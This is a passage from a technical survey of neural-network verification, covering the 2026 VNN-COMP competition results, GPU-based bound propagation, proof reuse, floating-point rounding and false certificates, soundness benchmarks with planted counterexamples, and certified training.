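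The refutation does not directly produce a faster verifier, even in theory. The new algorithms carry over to problems that translate into 3-SAT with few extra variables, such as finding a small set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that a translation with about n log n variables is already too large to preserve the speedup. A direct translation of a network would describe its arithmetic bit by bit, so the number of variables would grow with the number of weights, and two consecutive layers of 1,000 neurons have a million weights between them.

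Neither algorithm is of practical use to a verifier in its present form, either. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated the problem size at which Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best earlier ones. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, an improved version becomes faster at about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2²⁶⁶). For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is 2^(8.6 billion) variables. OpenAI's algorithm has even larger crossover points.

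### The 2026 competition

The annual VNN-COMP competition measures how verifiers perform on problems that people have posed. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, which the organisers ran on rented machines of equal cost. The regular track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks, and an extended track had 245 more in six benchmarks. A correct verdict earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earned nothing. The organisers then rescaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100 points.

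The table gives results from the regular track for the first five tools and for SuperSimple, which doesn't split into cases. A problem counts as solved if the tool proved the property or found a counterexample.

| Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Problems solved | Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | CIFAR-100 | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 100% | 80.0% | 63.3% |
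| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 100% | 79.0% | 55.0% |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 100% | 59.5% | 26.7% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 98.4% | 68.5% | 33.3% |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 95.2% | 52.5% | 5.0% |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 49.5% | 16.5% | 18.3% |

α,β-CROWN also won every benchmark in the extended track, with 600 points to Vibecheck's 574. It had won the previous year too, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. NeuralSAT's score in 2026 includes penalties for incorrect answers.

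Finding counterexamples is easier than proving properties. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, using little more than a standard attack. But it proved only 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. On the CIFAR-100 and certified-training benchmarks, the two tools found the same number of counterexamples, but SuperSimple proved no properties.

The share of problems that tools solve depends heavily on how the proposers chose the problems. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark, has 186 properties of the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified with Reluplex. Their runs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved every problem within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, but these networks are very small. The tools proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

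The CIFAR-100 benchmark uses two image classifiers with 17 and 19 convolutional layers and 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Of 200 properties, α,β-CROWN proved 127, found counterexamples to 33 and left 40 undecided after 100 seconds each. The benchmark's proposers had already removed every image that plain CROWN could verify, so the share solved would be higher on a random sample of images.

Konstantin Kaulen designed the certified-training benchmark around problems that are still hard. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, using about 35 days of computing time without a result. The developers had trained these networks with a verifier's bounds, which usually makes verification easier. The timeout rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks. One CIFAR-10 network had 658 timeouts,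 while a wider version with the same ε had 1,433. Because the robustness of the timed-out images is unknown, the certified accuracy of such a network is only a lower bound.

For the competition, Kaulen chose ten images per network, including three that had timed out and three that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. The time limits averaged six minutes per problem. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 problems (63%), proving 27 properties and finding 11 counterexamples. This is compatible with the 95% of queries it finished in Kaulen's full run, because the competition sample was deliberately hard.

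### A verifier written with AI

The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the code under a person's direction. Vibecheck combines many of the methods in earlier sections, including zonotopes, α-CROWN-style slope optimisation, integer programming and case splitting on a GPU.

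Vibecheck solved only 56 fewer problems than α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of published research by a large group. The same Stony Brook laboratory also entered nnenum, a tool it had started developing years earlier, and that placed eleventh. This suggests that reimplementing known verification methods now takes much less work. The result is weaker evidence that AI can invent better methods, although the developers write that the GPU splitting method may be new.

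The organisers do not list Vibecheck among the tools with incorrect results, but trusting its 1,947 proofs, unlike its 1,161 counterexamples, requires trusting its code.

### Bound propagation on GPUs

The teams could choose between a 64-core machine without a GPU and machines with fewer cores and a GPU. The eight highest-placed tools all used a GPU. The subproblems of a branch-and-bound search share the same weight matrices, so a verifier can propagate the bounds for many of them through the network at once. Linear programming solvers, by contrast, run long sequences of small steps, each of which depends on the one before.

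Memory is the main limit for large networks. If every neuron's bound could refer to every other neuron, the coefficients for a network with n neurons would form an n × n table. For VGG-16, an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons, the table would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ entries and take up 740 terabytes at four bytes per entry. The GPUs in the competition had 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory.

Almost all of these entries are zero or repeat other entries, because a neuron in a convolutional layer depends only on a small window of the previous layer, and a ReLU's bounds depend only on its own input. Fast verifiers store only the entries they need, but their programmers must work out by hand how each operation changes the pattern of stored entries.

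### Compiling an analyser

Researchers usually define an abstract domain one neuron at a time, as in the two-neuron example, whereas a fast program has to process whole layers. Translating the first form into the second is easy to get wrong. Suppose a program multiplies the table

1 2
3 4

by the pair (1, 10). If the pair applies to the columns, the result is

1 20
3 40

and if it applies to the rows, the result is

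1 2
30 40

Standard numerical libraries choose one of these by a fixed rule. A wrong choice makes the verifier compute the wrong bounds without any error message.

*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) introduces Neuton, which does the translation automatically. The user writes the rules for a single neuron in ConstraintFlow, a small language in which DeepPoly takes about 20 lines. Neuton tracks what each dimension of each table stands for, so it can determine from the rules whether the pair above belongs to the rows or the columns. It also stores tables as blocks that follow the network's layers. Singh and colleagues proved that the translation preserves the meaning of the original rules.

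In tests of eight analyses on 32 networks, Neuton was competitive with hand-written libraries where such libraries existed. Without its block format and optimisations, the same translation was 30 times slower on average and often crashed or timed out. Four of the analyses had never run on real networks before. One of them, SkipPoly, was as precise as DeepPoly on all 32 networks and at least as fast on half of them.

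Neuton still recomputes the pattern of stored entries in every analysis. Scepter, which Singh and colleagues built on Neuton in 2026, computes it once for each network architecture. In a network with a convolution over windows of three neurons, then a ReLU layer, then another such convolution, back-substitution from an output first reaches three ReLUs. Each ReLU has its own slope, so the coefficients no longer repeat from one window to the next and need a different storage format. The next step reaches five inputs, because three overlapping windows of three cover five neurons. The architecture determines all of this, regardless of the weights or the perturbation set.

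Scepter records these facts in advance and generates a program that contains little besides the numerical work, so the GPU spends less time waiting for instructions from the CPU. The program works for any weights and input region, as long as the architecture and input shapes stay the same. In exact arithmetic, it computes the same bounds as the general version.

Averaged over the networks that both systems could handle, Scepter was 12 to 44 times faster than Neuton on a GPU, depending on the analysis, and used 2.6 times less memory. For DeepPoly, it was 5.7 times faster than auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN, and 22 times faster than another tool, IVAN. It also completed DeepPoly on two networks that defeated all the other implementations in the comparison:

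| Network | Neurons | DeepPoly analysis completed by |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 968,000 | Scepter and at least one other implementation |
| ResNet50 | 2.94 million | Scepter only |
| VGG-16 | 13.6 million | Scepter only |

An analysis finishes when the program has computed bounds for every output, but those bounds may still be too loose to prove anything. The table therefore shows how large a network DeepPoly can process, not how large a network it can certify.

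In a separate experiment that counted proofs, Singh and colleagues ran the same input-splitting procedure twice, once with Scepter computing the DeepPoly bounds and once with auto_LiRPA. With a limit of 25 seconds per problem, the Scepter version proved 68 properties on which the auto_LiRPA version timed out. Input splitting suits Scepter because the procedure analyses the same network repeatedly on smaller regions.

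Speed alone has a limited effect on the hardest problems. If each additional level of splits doubles the number of subproblems, a verifier that is 5.7 times faster can search only two or three levels deeper in the same time, and one that is 44 times faster can search only five levels deeper.

### Reusing proofs

Another way to save time is to reuse part of one proof in the next. This is most promising when a single image produces many similar queries. For example, an attacker who may change any three pixels of a 784-pixel image has about 80 million sets of pixels to choose from. Verifiers reduce the number of queries by proving robustness for larger sets of pixels that together cover every set of three, but many queries remain.

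Proof sharing stores an intermediate result from a successful proof as a template. Suppose a verifier has shown that the network gives the right answer whenever the values at layer 2 lie in a certain box. That box becomes the template. If a later query produces a box at layer 2 that fits inside it, the property holds for that query too, and the verifier can skip the remaining layers. To make a template, the verifier finds the largest perturbation set it can certify around an image, then widens the resulting box at the chosen layer as long as the rest of the proof still holds.

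Templates are usually boxes because checking whether one box lies inside another takes only two comparisons per neuron. Zonotopes would fit the values more closely, but Froese and colleagues' hardness results also apply to checking whether one zonotope lies inside another.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for the speedup. Let L be the number of layers, k the layer with the template, and ρ the share of queries that fit inside a template. Let c be the time spent on making and checking templates, as a share of the total time without them. If every layer takes equally long, then

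speedup = 1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L)

For a network with seven layers, a template at layer 2 and c = 0.05, the speedup is 1.6 if 60% of the queries fit the template. The method breaks even at 7% and slows verification down below that. A template at an earlier layer saves more work per match.

Unstable neurons, whose intervals cross zero, limit how many queries one template can cover. A neuron that is unstable in one query is also unstable in any template that contains that query. Ten queries with 20 unstable neurons each, none of them shared, would need a template with 200, which is an entire layer in the networks that Das and colleagues studied. The verifier has to approximate all of those ReLUs at once, and the bounds usually become too loose to prove the template. Using more templates makes each one easier to prove, but making and checking them takes longer.

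Das and colleagues measured the share of neurons that stay stable across all queries, for networks trained in six different ways. When this share was low, templates were unlikely to save time. The share of queries that fitted a template also varied widely between networks. Their tool, FastCert, tests a small sample of queries, then chooses the layers for the templates or decides not to use any. On attacks that change a few pixels arbitrarily, it was on average 1.13 times faster than the previous template method, or about 12% less time. Part of that gain comes from avoiding templates where they would have slowed the verifier down.

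Incremental verification applies the same idea to a network that has changed slightly, for instance because its developer rounded the weights to save memory. Earlier work reused templates between a network and its rounded version. If the layers after the template have changed, the verifier must prove the template again, but only once for all the queries that fit inside it.

A verifier can also reuse a branch-and-bound tree after the network's weights change. The tree's cases still cover every input, because each neuron's input is still either at most 0 or at least 0. The verifier can start from the old leaves, compute their bounds for the new network and split further wherever a proof fails. If the old tree is still sufficient, this saves about half of the bound computations needed to build the same tree from scratch, because the verifier skips the inner nodes, which make up almost half of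 a binary tree.

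## Where proofs fail on real hardware and in real code

Most of the proofs described so far treat a network as a function on real numbers, but a deployed network runs on a processor that rounds the result of almost every operation. The verifier also rounds, and its code can contain bugs. A "holds" verdict can therefore be wrong even when the mathematics behind the method is right.

### Rounding

Networks commonly run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps 24 significant binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits. Near 100,000,000, the numbers that this format can represent are 8 apart. The sum 100,000,000 + 1 falls between two of them, so the processor rounds it back to 100,000,000. The order of the operations then changes the answer:

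(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In real arithmetic both lines equal 1. A neuron adds hundreds or thousands of terms, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and sometimes the number of inputs the program handles at once.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that a sound method has to account for rounding in both the network's execution and the verifier's own computation. The verifier can avoid rounding by using exact fractions, but the deployed network will still round.

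### False certificates

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that neglecting floating-point errors makes both complete and incomplete verifiers unsound in practice. To test a complete verifier, they trained robust networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and searched for pairs of images that refute the verdicts of MIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming. In each pair, MIPVerify had certified the network around the first image, but an ordinary implementation of the same network misclassified the second, which lay inside the certified region.

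The first image in each of these pairs was synthetic, so the pairs don't show whether real images are affected. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) showed that they are, by finding misclassified images within the certified radius of unaltered test images.

Jia and Rinard constructed networks that cause the incomplete verifier to give wrong verdicts. This matters when a company accepts an outside supplier's network because a verifier has certified it, since the supplier could design the network so that the verifier misses its faults.

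In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues also built networks for which a complete verifier computes the wrong robustness. They exploited rounding in the verifier's mixed-integer solver. Verifiers that propagate bounds and round them safely do not have this weakness.

Researchers showed in 2025 that a deceptive network can behave well in exact arithmetic and in some deployments, but swap its classes in another deployment that rounds differently. The verifier's verdict is then correct for the network in exact arithmetic but false for that deployment. Such networks misled every sound verifier their designers knew of.

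How much does rounding matter for a network that nobody designed to deceive? Murray tested a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified and that computes in exact fractions. The test used three image classifiers and looked for any pair of inputs that refuted a certificate. The size of the certified region at which such pairs turned up depended on the number format in which the network ran:

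| Format | Radius of the refuted certificates |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| 32-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The standard radii for these classifiers are Euclidean distances between 0.141 and 0.3. In 32-bit arithmetic, the falsely certified radii are therefore far too small to matter, and an attack at the standard radii refuted no certificate for a test image. The margin is much smaller in 16-bit arithmetic, where the largest falsely certified radius is only about 16 times smaller than the smallest standard radius.

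Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a million times larger. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard radius. The attack refuted 24 of those certificates. It also refuted 204 (2.5%) for the network that classifies pictures of clothing and 370 (7.9%) for the CIFAR-10 network. These are lower bounds, because the attack can miss counterexamples. The certifier could not distinguish the altered networks from the originals because it does not analyze their rounding.

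### Why outward rounding is not enough

Verifiers usually make interval analysis safe by outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The resulting interval always contains the answer in exact real arithmetic, but it may not contain the answer that the deployed network computes.

Suppose the verifier analyses the sum from the earlier example in the order (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000. The addition gives the interval [100,000,000, 100,000,008], and the subtraction leaves [0, 8], which contains both 0 and 1. If the verifier subtracts before adding 1, no step needs rounding and the interval is [1, 1]. That interval is correct for real numbers, but a network that computes the sum in the first order outputs 0.

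Outward rounding would cover the deployed network if the verifier were given the exact order and precision of the network's operations. Users rarely know these details, and a network may run on many different machines. Trying every order is infeasible, because there are more than 34 million ways to add just ten numbers two at a time.

A standard error bound holds for every order. If a program adds n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, its result differs from the exact sum by at most about

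(n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (sum of the absolute values)

as long as no number overflows. In the example the bound is about 24, so the verifier would have to report an interval of about [−23, 25]. For 1,000 terms of size 1, the bound is 0.06. The actual error is usually much smaller, but the verifier has to allow for the worst case at every neuron, and the allowances accumulate from layer to layer.

### Planting counterexamples

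Bugs are harder to bound than rounding errors. For a long time, developers looked for them mainly by comparing verifiers. If one tool reports "holds" and another finds a counterexample, the first is wrong. But if no tool finds a counterexample, the comparison can't distinguish a false proof from a valid one. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported "holds" on every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. The verdicts later turned out to be unsound because of how Marabou used an external solver.

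Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created problems with known counterexamples for *SoundnessBench*. They trained small networks to misclassify particular inputs chosen in advance, while classifying the surrounding inputs correctly. A verifier usually tries a quick attack before it attempts a proof, so an easily found counterexample would end the test before the proof step. They therefore kept only the counterexamples that were missed by both a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and a second suite of attacks. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. They also added ordinary problems, so that developers could not assume that every property was false.

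In the two networks examined more closely, the hidden counterexamples were, on average, within about 0.0003 and 0.0007 of inputs that the network classifies correctly. The perturbation radii were 0.5 and 0.2, so an attack has to find a very small region inside a much larger one.

The tests exposed bugs in three verifiers:

| Verifier | Affected networks | False "holds" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | Average pooling | 10 of 20 |
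| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | Average pooling | 7 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | Average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | Average pooling | 4 of 20 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Tanh activations and vision transformers | 29 of 38 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, though neither supported the vision transformers.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed because both compute bounds with the library auto_LiRPA, which had a bug in its treatment of average pooling. A pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the average at each position. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, but a window that covers three values may move by only one, so that neighbouring averages share inputs. When the assumption was false, auto_LiRPA computed invalid bounds without any warning. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou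 and colleagues sent them the test cases. Agreement between the two verifiers would have been weak evidence here, since both relied on the same faulty code. Marabou's developers suspect that its failure comes from its interaction with a commercial solver, but nobody has found the exact cause.

The annual verification competition now includes a version of SoundnessBench. Kaulen and colleagues report that every problem in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so a developer could have avoided penalties by making their tool never answer "holds" on that benchmark. The 2026 version mixes true and false properties. Five tools each proved 14 of its 60 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 others.

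The SAT ReLU benchmark tests soundness with networks that encode logical formulas. Edoardo Manino generated 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that do not, so the correct verdict for every network is known. The benchmark covers only a narrow kind of network with a single hidden layer, but it can expose wrong verdicts in either direction, whereas a planted counterexample can only expose a false "holds".

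### Errors in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools had at least one error in the regular track, counting incorrect verdicts and missing or invalid counterexamples as errors.

| Tool | Errors | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Sentence classification (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | Sentence classification (54), three other benchmarks (4) |
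| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shifts (7), collision avoidance (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate's total is weak evidence about its proofs, because its developer, David Shriver, attributes the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. Running the network on the submitted input exposes this kind of error. A false "holds" is more dangerous, because a tool loses points for it only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

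SobolBox shows how much this scoring rule can miss. It samples many inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports "holds" if none violates the property. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers still credited SobolBox with 204 proved properties, including nine on the image-generation benchmark, where no other tool proved more than eight.

The result for ACT on vision transformers also deserves suspicion. ACT answered "holds" on all 200 problems and took first place on that benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT received no penalty because nobody found a counterexample. Marabou's false proofs in 2023 followed the same pattern on a similar benchmark, though this is not evidence of a bug in ACT. The benchmark's proposers had removed most images for which an attack succeeds, and they warn that it may fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

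As a safeguard, ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values fall inside the computed bounds. A single value outside them proves that the bounds are wrong. This check takes little compute and works for any verifier that exposes its bounds, but because it covers only sampled inputs, it can miss an error that affects few of them.

The organisers say they will explore using the known answers as the standard of correctness where a benchmark has them.

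### What counts as a counterexample

Even checking a counterexample involves rounding. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it satisfied the constraints to within a small tolerance. This enlarged the set of allowed inputs, so the relaxed property could be false when the original was true. One tool could then prove the original property while another refuted the relaxed version, and both answers would count as correct.

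In 2026, the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the specified set. They ran the network on that input with a fixed version of one software package and sorted the results into three groups:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points and can prove another tool's "holds" verdict wrong.
- If the output misses a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the counterexample earns full points but cannot count against another tool.
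- Otherwise, the counterexample is incorrect and the tool loses points.

The tolerance exists because a real counterexample can lie so close to the boundary that one program confirms it and another rejects it. Suppose the property is that an output y stays below 2.5. A verifier finds an input for which it computes y = 2.50002, but the organisers' software computes 2.49997. The verifier may be right, so penalising it would be unfair, but the counterexample is too uncertain to overturn another tool's proof.

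Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise. The organisers' software also rounds, so its output is not the true value either. Using one fixed version of the software makes the decisions repeatable, but a different version could decide some borderline cases differently.

### Ambiguous files

A verifier can also prove the wrong statement. It usually reads the network from an ONNX file and the property from a VNN-LIB file. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) found that neither format precisely defined what its files mean. For example, the ONNX documentation described convolution in one sentence without a formula, and other entries referred readers to outside software libraries for details. Two programs can therefore interpret the same file differently, and a proof about one interpretation does not cover the other.

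Properties were also hard to check by eye. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics became a file of about two thousand lines for a small image. The person writing the file had to negate the property, so that it described a counterexample.

VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and strict rules for data types. All benchmarks in the regular track offered a version of their properties in the new format. The network files still use ONNX, and a working group has begun to develop a stricter ONNX profile for safety-related systems.

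### Accounting for rounding

Murray's own certifier covers the rounded network as well as the ideal one. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast a network's output can change. If the input moves by a Euclidean distance of d, the margin between two class scores changes by at most Ld. The network is therefore robust within a radius ε whenever

margin > Lε

In the introductory example, a small network gave the input (1, 0.3) a score of 1.3 for class A and 0.7 for class B, a margin of 0.6. The network's weight matrix can increase distances by a factor of at most √2, the ReLUs never increase them, and taking the difference between the two scores can increase them by at most another factor of √2. Multiplying these factors gives L = 2, which proves robustness for every ε below 0.6/2 = 0.3.

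The rounded network has no such constant, because rounding can move an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray keeps the constant of the ideal network and computes a separate allowance D for rounding, which must hold at every input within the radius. In essence, the check becomes

margin > Lε + D

If D were 0.01, the certified radius in the example would shrink from 0.3 to 0.295. The certifier also checks that no intermediate value can become too large for the number format.

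The allowance removed few certificates on most of the networks that Murray tested. It removed more on CIFAR-10, but running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment gave a tighter D and restored most of the lost certificates. The method takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor, and Murray used it on a test set of 500,000 examples from particle physics.

ERAN, an older verifier with a floating-point-sound mode, fared much worse in Murray's comparison. In 32-bit arithmetic, its GPU version certified almost nothing on four of five image classifiers because its allowance for rounding error was so large. Even after Murray reduced that allowance below what soundness requires, ERAN lost most of its certificates on three of them. PyRAT also offers floating-point soundness, but its developers claim this only for analyses on CPUs, and PyRAT relies on GPUs for large networks.

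Users of Murray's method still have to trust that the deployed system follows the standard rules for rounding. Some systems replace extremely small numbers with zero, and these need a modified version of the theory. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks. Smooth activations such as the sigmoid would need further work, because computing them introduces additional rounding errors.

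### Formally verified certifiers

Tobler and colleagues formally proved that their certifier is sound for a network in real arithmetic, and noted that this assumption was necessary. Murray's false certificates do not contradict that proof, because the deployed system does not satisfy the assumption.

Murray formalised the extended theory in the proof assistant Rocq, which checks every step of a mathematical proof. The theory includes a faster way to bound how much a matrix can lengthen a vector. Tobler and colleagues computed this bound in exact fractions, which becomes prohibitively slow for larger networks. Murray's version uses 64-bit arithmetic and tracks its rounding errors, so it is orders of magnitude faster and still never underestimates the true value.

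The proof does not cover the program Murray ran in the experiments, which is a separate Python implementation. A user has to trust that code, Rocq itself, and a few standard facts about matrices that the proof assumes.

Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop much of the formal proof and the Python program. Their use is no reason to doubt the individual proof steps, because Rocq checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it. But it makes the parts Rocq does not check more important, and Murray reviewed the definitions, assumptions and main theorem statements by hand.

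### Automatic checks of transformers

Most verifiers rely on soundness proofs that their designers wrote by hand, one for each abstract transformer. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProveSound, which generates these proofs automatically. The designer writes the transformer in ConstraintFlow, the small language described earlier, and ProveSound translates its soundness condition into a query for an SMT solver.

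For an unstable ReLU, the solver would look for numbers l < 0 < u and l ≤ h ≤ u that violate

ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l) / (u − l)

No such numbers exist, so the upper line is sound. Suppose the designer had forgotten one term and written

ReLU(h) ≤ uh / (u − l)

With l = −2, u = 2 and h = 2, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1. The solver would return these values as a counterexample, which helps the designer find the mistake.

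Other operations are harder because the theorem has to cover every possible network. A DeepPoly bound can refer to neurons anywhere in earlier layers, and a whole network of 10,000 neurons could have about 100 million connections to describe. Singh and colleagues instead create a small symbolic network that contains only the neurons a transformer can refer to. Its variables can stand for the corresponding part of any real network, so a single proof covers networks with any number of layers and millions of parameters per layer.

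ProveSound checks the mathematical rules, not the code of existing libraries such as auto_LiRPA. A rule for average pooling could be correct in ConstraintFlow while a library implements it wrongly. Neuton narrows this gap by compiling the checked rules directly into a program, but users still have to trust the compiler and the SMT solver. The rules also assume real-number arithmetic, so the proof does not cover rounding.

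### Transformers written by a language model

Automatic checking allows us to accept abstract transformers from an unreliable source. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) use a language model to propose transformers in ConstraintFlow, and accept only those that ProveSound proves sound.

One example from Gu and colleagues is HardSigmoid, an activation function that equals 0 up to −3, rises in a straight line to 1 at 3, and stays at 1. They know of no earlier DeepPoly transformer for it that is sound for every input range. For a ReLU, the line between the two ends of the graph is a sound upper bound, but the same method can fail for HardSigmoid. On the range [−4, 4], it gives a line from (−4, 0) to (4, 1), which has a height of only 0.875 at 3, where the function has already reached 1. A line through (−4, 0) and (3, 1) never falls below the function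 on this range.

The search runs in rounds:

1. The language model proposes several transformers.
2. A separate program checks their syntax and data types, and a second model tries to repair any errors.
3. ProveSound tests the valid candidates. If one is sound, the search ends.
4. Otherwise, a cost function measures how far each candidate is from being sound. The best candidate and its counterexample go into the next prompt.

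Without the cost function, most failed attempts would look equally bad. Gu and colleagues prove that the search ends after finitely many rounds if each round lowers the cost and certain other conditions hold. In practice, the search can also stop without a result after a maximum number of attempts. For common operations, the transformers it found were about as good as handwritten ones.

A user doesn't have to trust the language model, since ProveSound rejects its mistakes. Anything ProveSound doesn't check remains a risk, and someone still has to define the activation function correctly. Soundness also doesn't guarantee precision. A transformer that always returns the range [0, 1] for HardSigmoid is sound but useless for most proofs.

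### Proofs that another program can check

A proof-producing verifier outputs a proof of each "holds" verdict, and a much simpler program checks it. Unlike the remedies above, this approach doesn't depend on making the verifier itself trustworthy. However complicated the verifier is, the checker rejects any faulty proof that a bug in the search produces.

For a ReLU network, the evidence can consist of the finished branch-and-bound tree and a short calculation for each leaf. In the two-neuron example, the property was that y never exceeds 2.5, and one leaf covered the case where both neurons are active. There y = 2x₁, and the input set requires x₁ ≤ 1. A counterexample would need y > 2.5. The verifier supplies the multiplier 2 for the constraint x₁ ≤ 1, and the checker derives

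2.5 < y = 2x₁ ≤ 2

which is impossible. The checker does the same for every other leaf and confirms that the leaves cover all cases. It doesn't have to search for multipliers or choose splits, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding.

Omri Isac and colleagues published a proof-producing method for neural networks in 2022. As Zhou and colleagues note, it works only with a specific verifier, so it cannot check the verdicts of most other tools. The proofs can also be large, because they need a calculation for every leaf of the proof tree, and hard problems can have hundreds of thousands of leaves.

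The user still has to trust the checker and make sure it reads the network and the property correctly. If the proof is about real arithmetic, rounding may also change the deployed network's answer.

Ladner and colleagues write that a longer-term goal of the competition is to require proofs for "holds" verdicts. Under such a rule, SobolBox could no longer earn points by sampling, and ACT would have to justify each of its 200 verdicts on the vision transformers.

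## Training networks so that they can be certified

The methods so far analyse a network that is already trained. Certified training instead includes a verifier's bounds in the training loss, which favours weights that make those bounds tight.

### Why ordinary and adversarial training fall short

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy. For scores z and correct class y, it is

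L(z, y) = log(1 + sum over wrong classes i of exp(zᵢ − z_y))

The loss is close to 0 when the correct class scores far higher than every other class, and it grows as that margin shrinks. Ordinary training computes the loss only at the training images, so it does not ensure that the network classifies nearby inputs correctly.

Adversarial training attacks each training image, usually with PGD, and lowers the network's loss on the attacked image. The resulting networks resist attacks well but are very hard to certify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained two networks this way on CIFAR-10, both with the seven-layer CNN-7 architecture usually used for tests in this field. AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, gave an upper bound on their robustness, and a complete verifier gave a lower bound on the first 500 test images.

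| ε | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |

At 2/255, the attacks fail on 73% of the images, but the verifier can prove almost none of them robust.

The small network from the introduction shows how this can happen. Let a be the weight on x₁:

h₁ = max(0, ax₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, ax₁ − x₂)

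The original network had a = 1. At the input (1, 0.3) with ε = 0.2, the smallest margin h₁ − h₂ that any attack can reach is 0.2. It is also 0.2 for a = 0.25. But interval analysis gives a lower bound of

0.2 − 0.4a

which is −0.2 for a = 1 and 0.1 for a = 0.25. Intervals therefore prove robustness only for the second network. The worst attack produces the same loss on both, so adversarial training does not favour the network that is easier to verify.

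### The certified loss

Ideally, training would minimise the worst-case loss, the highest value of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in the perturbation set. Computing that value exactly is as hard as complete verification. An attack gives a lower bound on it, and a verifier gives an upper bound. To get the upper bound, the verifier computes a number uᵢ for each wrong class i such that

zᵢ − z_y ≤ uᵢ for every input in the perturbation set

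and the certified loss puts these numbers into cross-entropy:

L_ver = log(1 + sum over wrong classes i of exp(uᵢ))

For the small network with a = 1, the different losses are:

| Loss computed from | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original input | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| The worst attack | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| The interval bound | −0.2 | 0.80 |

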